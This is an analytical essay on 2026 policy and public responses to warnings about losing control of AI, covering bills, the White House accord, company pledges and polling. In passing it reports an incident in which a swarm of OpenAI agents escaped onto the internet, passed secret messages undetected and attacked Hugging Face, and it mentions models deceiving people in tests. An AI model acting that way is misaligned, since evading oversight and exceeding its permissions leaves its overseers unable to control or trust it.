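Between September and early December 2026, an American senator, a British prime minister and the heads of several AI companies publicly called for limits on AI that people might lose control of. Speeches cost little, so it helps to place each case on a scale with five steps:

1. Mention. Someone in office, or an institution, talks about the danger in public.
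2. Endorsement. They say that the danger is real and that somebody should act on it.
3. Proposal. They put forward a measure specific enough for outsiders to tell whether anyone has broken it. A voluntary pledge stays at this step however many people sign it, because nobody can make them keep it.
4. Binding rule. A law, order or treaty obliges someone to do something.
5. Enforcement. An authority uses its powers, for example to fine a company or stop a training run.

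Each case also needs a label for the danger it addresses, and the best guide to the label is what the measure would do. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders drafted in March, opens with experts' warnings of catastrophe, but it would stop data center construction.

| Case in 2026 | Step | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June | Enforcement | National security |
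| Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | Endorsement, plus one company pledge | Mainly loss of control |
| Pro-Human Assembly, 15 September | Endorsement | Loss of control, child safety, China, company power |
| Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, 23 September | Proposal | Mainly loss of control, some misuse |
| White House accord, 29 September | Proposal (voluntary) | Misuse, and AI that hacks without permission |
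| Order renaming AI, 29 September | Binding rule | None |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, 12 November | Proposal | Threats to humanity |
| Amodei's plan for legislation, 30 November | Proposal | Loss of control and misuse |
| Burnham's speech, 30 November | Endorsement, with a proposal to follow | Loss of control |

The two cases that got furthest were both the work of the Trump administration, and neither is clearly about loss of control.

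### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced on 3 September that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

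Their main argument is the risk of losing control of AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the July incident at OpenAI in which, by its account, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and went undetected for nearly two weeks. The announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the publicity around his resignation can't have prompted the bill.

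The bill defines superintelligence more loosely than usual. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the term covers any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The usual definition requires an AI to beat the best humans in nearly all domains. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator could apply the ban to products now on sale.

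*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier to the bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

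President Trump could still veto the bill. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* makes this point about AI legislation in general. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

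Support for the bill is also uneven among people who share the worry. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors and declined to endorse the ban, saying it wanted "a more measured approach".

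### Smaller bills with sponsors from both parties

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three narrower bills, each backed by a Republican and a Democrat. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency work out how to discover and control AI agents.

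All three bills deal at least partly with loss of control, so politicians of both parties have now backed concrete measures against it. That meets the first half of this test's threshold. The second half requires those politicians to keep their seats, which isn't very demanding yet because none of the bills has required voters to give anything up.

Progress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on 17 September Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the Frontier Act, was still hoping for a hearing in November. The eleven bills cover most of a wider AI package, and none had reached the House floor.

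Congress is responding faster to concerns about electricity than to warnings of catastrophe. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect ordinary customers from the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Someone who counted every "AI bill" as a response to the warnings would badly overestimate how far Congress has taken them up.

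California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress and already have safety laws for frontier models, the most capable systems. Saxena reports that the federal package would replace these laws with national rules. Depending on what it required, a federal law could move the country up the scale while leaving Californians with weaker rules than they have now.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

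On 15 September, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports little sign that the two headline speakers agreed on what to do. Sanders talked about machines that surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers", attacked the arrogance of technology leaders and called for the removal of Chinese nationals from American AI labs.

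The event is better evidence of a shared dislike of AI companies than of concern about superintelligence across party lines, though people often cite it first to show such concern. The other guests included actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and many of them had reasons for wanting curbs on AI that would remain if superintelligence were impossible. Bannon also holds no office, so the Republicans who put their names to the smaller bills are stronger evidence of support across party lines.

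### How many legislators have spoken

A reliable count of legislators who have warned about extinction is hard to find. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a page called *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, which collects 14 quotations, most of them from American politicians, and gives no total. The page is meant to show that officials are taking notice, so it leaves out anyone who dismissed the idea. About half the quotations mention doomsday or losing control. In others, the speaker says only that the industry is unregulated or that nobody knows what the future holds.

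Tech Policy Press, which published the roundup by Lau and colleagues, tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies. Its tracker covers chips, surveillance, data centers and Elon Musk's satellites, so we can't use its totals to answer this question either.

Counting sponsors is cruder but easier to check. By mid-September, the three smaller bills and the proposed ban had about a dozen known sponsors in total, roughly 2% of the 535 members of Congress. That is a minimum, since other members may have signed on later and many more have probably said something alarming about AI. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten House members from both parties who urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. A proper count of statements would decide in advance which words qualify,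 record the date and source of each statement, and include members who call the danger imaginary.

### What company leaders have asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) said that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what more capable misaligned systems might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

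Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

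The second essay, on 30 November, turned the call into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main parts: risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successor. This wait directly addresses loss of control, because it is meant to keep humans involved while AI improves AI.

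Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had criticized the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

That suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators that a small rival can't. But it doesn't explain everything Anthropic has done. The company says it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI had earlier paused training on a model for a little over two weeks. Delays put a company at a disadvantage in a race, though both companies chose how long theirs would last and could end them at any time.

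Anthropic also listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Such a warning is unusual in a prospectus, even though lawyers include nearly every imaginable risk because investors can sue over any that are left out.

### The White House accord

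Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch and reached a one-page agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each signatory promised four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks and stop AI systems from hacking other computers unintentionally. The accord touches on loss of control in this last promise and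 in a general one to monitor alignment.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Each company could therefore, in principle, choose who tests its systems and how. The accord allows for its measures to become law later, but for now it is a voluntary proposal that commits the companies to less than Amodei had already asked governments to impose on them.

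In June, the same administration issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release. Yet that month the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government that can do this doesn't need a new law to stop a dangerous model. But export controls exist to protect national security, so officials can use them without believing that AI might escape human control.

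### A new name for AI

Trump signed a second document that day, ordering federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. He had explained the idea at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's text.

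The order's first section describes systems so capable that they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", but the order defines its new term much more broadly. The definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, including a spam filter or a chess program, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set.

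The order therefore brought the word to a much larger audience but removed the part of its meaning that frightens people. Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." That is a promise of ordinary industrial policy in the order's sense of the word, but in the researchers' sense it is a promise to help build the machines that the warnings are about. Common Dreams concluded that Trump did not know the term had another meaning, which is plausible, but the effect on listeners is the same whether he knew or not.

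Three practical problems follow.

- A federal report on "the risks of super intelligence" may now be about biased hiring software.
- A respondent who tells a pollster that she has heard of superintelligence may have heard only the new brand name. Pollsters can avoid this by describing the idea instead of naming it.
- Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may seem to want to outlaw chatbots.

The Sanders bill has its own definition, so the order doesn't change what the bill would prohibit. But the order called for a proposed legal definition of the new term within 60 days, along with suggested amendments to existing laws. If Congress adopted the broad meaning, anyone who wanted to regulate superhuman AI would need another word for it.

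The order ranks as a binding rule on the scale, but it only governs the words agencies use, so it does not count as taking up the warning.

### A British speech and a Californian lawsuit

Prime Minister Andy Burnham focused on loss of control in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

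This is a stronger endorsement than any from the White House, but the compact has no agreed text and no signatories. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also suggested international principles should come before a British AI law. That order makes sense for a country with few frontier developers, but it means a binding British rule may have to wait for other governments.

The lawsuit, by contrast, relies on rules that already bind companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit uses Californian law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier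 AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs want existing law enforced, but they did not need a judge to accept their argument before filing. Until a court rules, the suit is a proposal by campaigners and doesn't show that the courts have taken up the concern.

### Has the idea become respectable, or has it been absorbed?

All this could be read as a sign that the warning has become respectable. In May 2023 the heads of the main AI companies went no further than signing the extinction statement. Three years later one of them is proposing waiting periods measured in days, a prime minister has made human control a diplomatic aim, and members of both American parties are writing bills. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on what to prepare for, says bipartisan support is emerging for measures "from mandatory kill switches to bans on AI superintelligence". That is true of the kill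 switch, but the ban does not have bipartisan sponsors, since one is a Democrat and the other is an independent who sits with the Democrats.

The other reading is that institutions defuse an alarm by adopting its language while changing little else, which political scientists call co-optation. The White House's response fits this description well. Over three weeks, it responded to a public outcry with a denial, a lunch, a page of unenforceable promises and a new name for the technology. The companies were photographed with the president and kept the power to choose their own auditors.

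Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different institutions. Respectability seems beyond doubt in talk and draft bills, since a politician can now raise loss of control without looking odd. Absorption better describes federal action so far. It fits the AI companies less well, because a company that only wanted to calm people down would have little reason to delay its own next model.

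The two readings also lead to different predictions. If the accord is mostly for show, its outside auditors will seldom publish anything that embarrasses a signatory, and no release will be delayed because of them. If the idea has really taken hold in Congress, more Republicans will sponsor or cosponsor bills on loss of control when all bills have to be reintroduced in January, four months after the September headlines.

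## Finding out what people fear and whom they blame

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

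The most common fear is therefore misuse, although that month's warnings were mostly about loss of control. The question forced a choice, so the 52% may also take the other danger seriously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do harm. Misuse ranks first in both polls. But "harm to humanity" covers far more than extinction, including, for example, a swarm of agents shutting down every hospital computer in Ohio.

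We also can't tell from the question whom people imagine misusing AI. It could be a terrorist, a scammer, the Chinese government or Sam Altman. Polls do consistently find that people distrust companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a 2025 poll of likely voters by Demand Progress, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give enough weight to safety (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025).

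Many people who distrust AI executives still worry about the danger those executives warn of. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 74% distrusted the executives, so at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful.

### Jobs, power bills and the rich

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, raised several common worries about AI in one interview. His main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. Then he mentioned *The Terminator*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes him in its account of the October AP-NORC poll. About 8 in 10 adults in that poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

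People who worry about AI taking jobs tend to be more pessimistic about AI in general. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes a poll in which three quarters of people who were very worried about job losses were pessimistic about AI's future impact, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried at all. Worry about jobs may make people pessimistic about AI, or people who dislike AI for other reasons may expect the worst about jobs.

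Many people also expect the gains from AI to go to those who are already well off. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 44% of voters in December 2025 thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years, while 20% thought AI would reduce it. Better-off voters were more likely than poorer ones to expect an increase. Sanders appeals to this feeling when he says that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made nearly all the decisions about AI.

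In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who work on AI safety condemned the attack, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered it, some under their full names. The man police arrested had written about extinction, but Transformer links the cheering to anger at unaccountable billionaires. A reporter selected these comments, so they don't show how common that anger is.

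Data centers give people something nearby to be angry about. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). By September about 60% of voters, regardless of party, wanted limits on new ones, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

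Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centers and fear of extinction are "two distinct channels" of hostility to AI. The timing partly supports this. The March poll came six months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that anger rose from 19% of Americans in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and most of that rise also came before he resigned.

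Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll, according to Transformer. A news story about "fear of AI" is therefore more likely to be about wages or deepfakes than about superintelligence, unless it quotes a poll question about superintelligence.

### What people want done

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and a smaller group wants it to stop. CBS News reported this in a September headline. The share who say they want it to stop depends on whether the pollster offers a middle option.

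Quinnipiac offered four options, and Politico, in the poll that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes, essentially offered two.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, via The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
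| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful or rapid development | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to pause at once until safety is proven | Just under two thirds in favour |

In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered slowing down as an option, 30% chose "stop". In Politico's, which did not, 48% chose "pause". If everyone who chose "stop" would also have chosen "pause", the other 18 points came mostly from people who would rather slow down, and almost two in five of that group would choose a pause. This estimate is rough because the polls had different samples, but it shows why the 48% is a poor measure of how many Americans want to halt AI.

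Politico's options also included reasons. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, the option to pause included the claims that AI is already good enough and that a pause would reduce risks, while the option to continue mentioned significant benefits. Someone who is content with their current chatbot might choose the pause without being afraid of AI.

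Safety rules are more popular than any pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. This result is more convincing because respondents accepted a stated drawback. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question asked people to agree or disagree with an appealing statement and mentioned no drawback, so it probably overstates support. But the group also had voters choose between policies, so that a tendency to agree couldn't inflate the result, and mandatory standards beat every alternative.

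People are less sure who should write the rules. Fox News found that 28% of voters preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first, which is odd given how few people trust it. Perhaps some voters think only engineers understand the technology, or trust politicians even less.

### Does the fear split along party lines?

Reports on Politico's poll stressed how similar the two sides were. Talking Points Memo, which is on the left, saw little difference between Republicans and Democrats. The Blaze, which is on the right, pointed out that 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. (Politico sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election.)

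The similarity is smaller once the other answers are added:

- At least a moderate risk: 17 + 26 + 29 = 72% on the left and 17 + 17 + 27 = 61% on the right, a gap of 11 points.
- Support for a pause: 58% on the left and 44% on the right, a gap of 14 points.
- If about 700 of the 2,064 respondents were on each side, each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Left and right probably differ modestly on both the fear and the remedy, and the 3-point difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The data therefore don't support the popular summary that the two sides share the fear and differ only about the remedy.

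Even a modest difference between left and right can matter to a politician. Voters on the left preferred a pause to continuing by 58% to 28%. Voters on the right were split almost evenly, 44% to 40%, so a Republican who backed a pause would be taking a side on an issue that divides the party's own voters.

Other polls found gaps of very different sizes. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues asked Americans whether AI will threaten the future of humanity and whether the government should regulate it strictly (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). The Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked about an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs.

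| Question | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work towards an AI treaty (Program for Public Consultation) | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Require an off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI will threaten humanity's future (Eichen and colleagues) | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk of destruction (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulate AI strictly (Eichen and colleagues) | 66% | 54% | 12 |
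| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, via Los Angeles Times) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

The parties disagree most about how fast AI should be developed, probably in part because of competition with China. Nearly half of Trump's voters told Politico that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead means taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Some Republicans may also be following Trump, who opposes slowing down. Republicans support a treaty almost as much as Democrats do, perhaps because it would restrain other countries too.

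Neither party has yet made the issue its own. AP-NORC found that few Americans think either one has an advantage in handling AI.

### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Several writers answered the September warnings by saying that the industry profits from them. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, focuses on who sets the terms of debate. He argues that technology companies have exploited old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists then assume the people building AI must know best. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a proven way to build market hype and steer regulation, while other people put up with pollution, fake nude images and disinformation.

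Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, says in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because people will assume that a technology able to wipe out civilization can also handle everyday tasks like answering email. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar case from the socialist left and treats investors as the audience for the pitch.

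The charge of insincerity is the weakest of these. Coxon's statement that "This is not a marketing stunt" is poor evidence against it, since a marketer would write that too. But TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees are generally more concerned. Evan Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to say to promote the company. And the warning is older than the companies, as Ball acknowledges when he mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

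It is harder to say whether the warnings help sales. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) points out that the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed growth to justify their stock market flotations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure", it concludes. Anthropic's flotation weakens that argument. Its shares began trading on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's post, and investors pushed them 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't scare investors away, though nobody can tell whether they attracted any.

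The companies' conduct gives people reason to be suspicious. TechCentral.ie reports that a few weeks before the September warnings, Altman and Elon Musk attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers where the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Both men then backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

Ball is right that building language models doesn't make someone an authority on how humanity might end. But some of the best-known people warning about that, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the leaders of MIRI, don't work for the AI industry.

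None of this settles whether the danger is real. A locksmith who says your lock is weak has a financial motive, but he may still be right. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this point to its own readers. It says that the insiders' probability estimates have little basis, but also that left-leaning critics are too quick to dismiss the warnings as more nonsense from oligarchs.

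### Does it distract from present harms?

A related objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such narratives distract people from the immediate harms of AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

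Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

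The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

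There was one sign of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed significance after the same correction (p = 0.051), and it was probably chance, because the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

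This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing an AI catastrophe leaves them less concerned about other problems. But it doesn't address everything the critics have in mind. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from weeks of alarming news. More importantly, even if individuals can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited space and governments have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

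*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the institutional version step by step. One of its premises is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the worry about extinction followed. The paper adds that even if the talk did bring in money, this would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

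The autumn of 2026 was a fair test of whether fear of catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms. Congress still acted on those harms, moving faster on data centers' energy costs than on loss of control, though it might have done even more about them without the September alarm.

### Expecting disaster and using a chatbot

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly one in four use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Worry doesn't seem to stop people from using chatbots. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users are worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans.

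Someone who expects disaster from AI but still asks it for a recipe may not be inconsistent. The three main explanations for this behavior predict different answers to other questions.

| Explanation | What the person thinks | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | "I said it was likely, but I don't really expect it" | Answers that change when the pollster asks again |
| Fatalism | "It's coming and nobody can stop it" | Little interest in pauses or laws |
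| Powerlessness | "Governments could stop it, but I can't" | Strong support for laws, with little change in personal habits |

People can expect superhuman AI to be developed and still want someone to resist it. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority of Americans believe it will be developed. But just under two thirds of the same sample supported an immediate pause, which would make little sense if most of them thought resistance was useless.

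Powerlessness better explains why 86% support safety standards while chatbot use keeps growing. After his remark about *The Terminator*, Theusch said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is right. If he gave up chatbots, he would lose whatever help they give him and the danger would be the same. People who worry about climate change are in a similar position when they book a flight.

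The Business Times applies this reasoning to Anthropic's new shareholders. The shareholders make money if the fears are overblown, and money will no longer matter if the fears are justified. The columnist calls this "both perverse and sensible". Buying shares is sensible for each investor, but their combined money helps pay for the next model.

Some of the answers must also reflect disbelief. Many people who call extinction "somewhat likely" have probably never thought about it before, and an opinion formed during a phone survey gives them no reason to change their habits. Using AI can also produce a milder disbelief. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a better Google search, and it is hard to fear a tool that struggles with spreadsheets. People can also reasonably use today's chatbots while fearing their successors.

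No published poll separates these groups. A pollster could do it by asking everyone who calls extinction likely whether any government could prevent it, then interviewing them again six months later.

### One big movement or a narrow one

People who want action on the risk of extinction from AI disagree about whether to ally with people angry about jobs, children's safety and data centers. The public's fears are so mixed that a broad coalition would be easy to assemble, but it is less clear what that coalition would ask for.

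Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer for the broad approach. He thinks worries about jobs, surveillance and children will bring out hundreds of protesters, and that extinction never will. A San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 supports him, since it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy thinks all these complaints have the same cause, a small group of investors and executives with too much power and no guardrails. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, talks of taking "side roads" to the destination.

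The commentator Anton Leicht fears that the movement would become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's grievances and drops extinction when the time comes to write a law. Policies that attract popular support, such as a moratorium on data centers, are not necessarily good ones. He also thinks the cause's main assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. Sherman's career illustrates the danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

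*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues, partly from Hoes and Gilardi's results, that concern about one danger from AI tends to strengthen concern about others. That favours McCoy on public opinion. But Leicht's objection is about legislation, where supporters of a bill have to give things up.

Bernie Sanders's actions support both sides. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026, and his data center bill in March was the kind of substitution Leicht fears. But by September he was proposing to ban superintelligence itself. Sanders, who usually talks about billionaires, had become the most prominent sponsor of the main demand of the movement to prevent human extinction from AI.

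A coalition seems more likely to help than to hurt, because a concern that ranks last on people's lists has little power by itself. How much it helps depends on what the coalition demands. One way to test a demand is to ask whether it would restrain a company training a superintelligence in an empty desert, with its own power station and no customers. Mandatory outside testing would, and so would a rule that the company must be able to shut the system down. Lower electricity bills and age limits for chatbots may be worth having, but they would not affect that company.

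## Testing whether people understand why alignment is hard

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who thinks models absorb human values from human text, can explain why alignment might be hard, but he rejects much of the warning about extinction and expects the problem to be manageable. Denise, the invented receptionist in Ohio, called extinction "somewhat likely" because she thinks AI could become conscious and resent us, so she accepts the warning without understanding the argument for it. If a pollster asked only how likely extinction is, Denise would seem to understand the warning better than Garriga-Alonso does.

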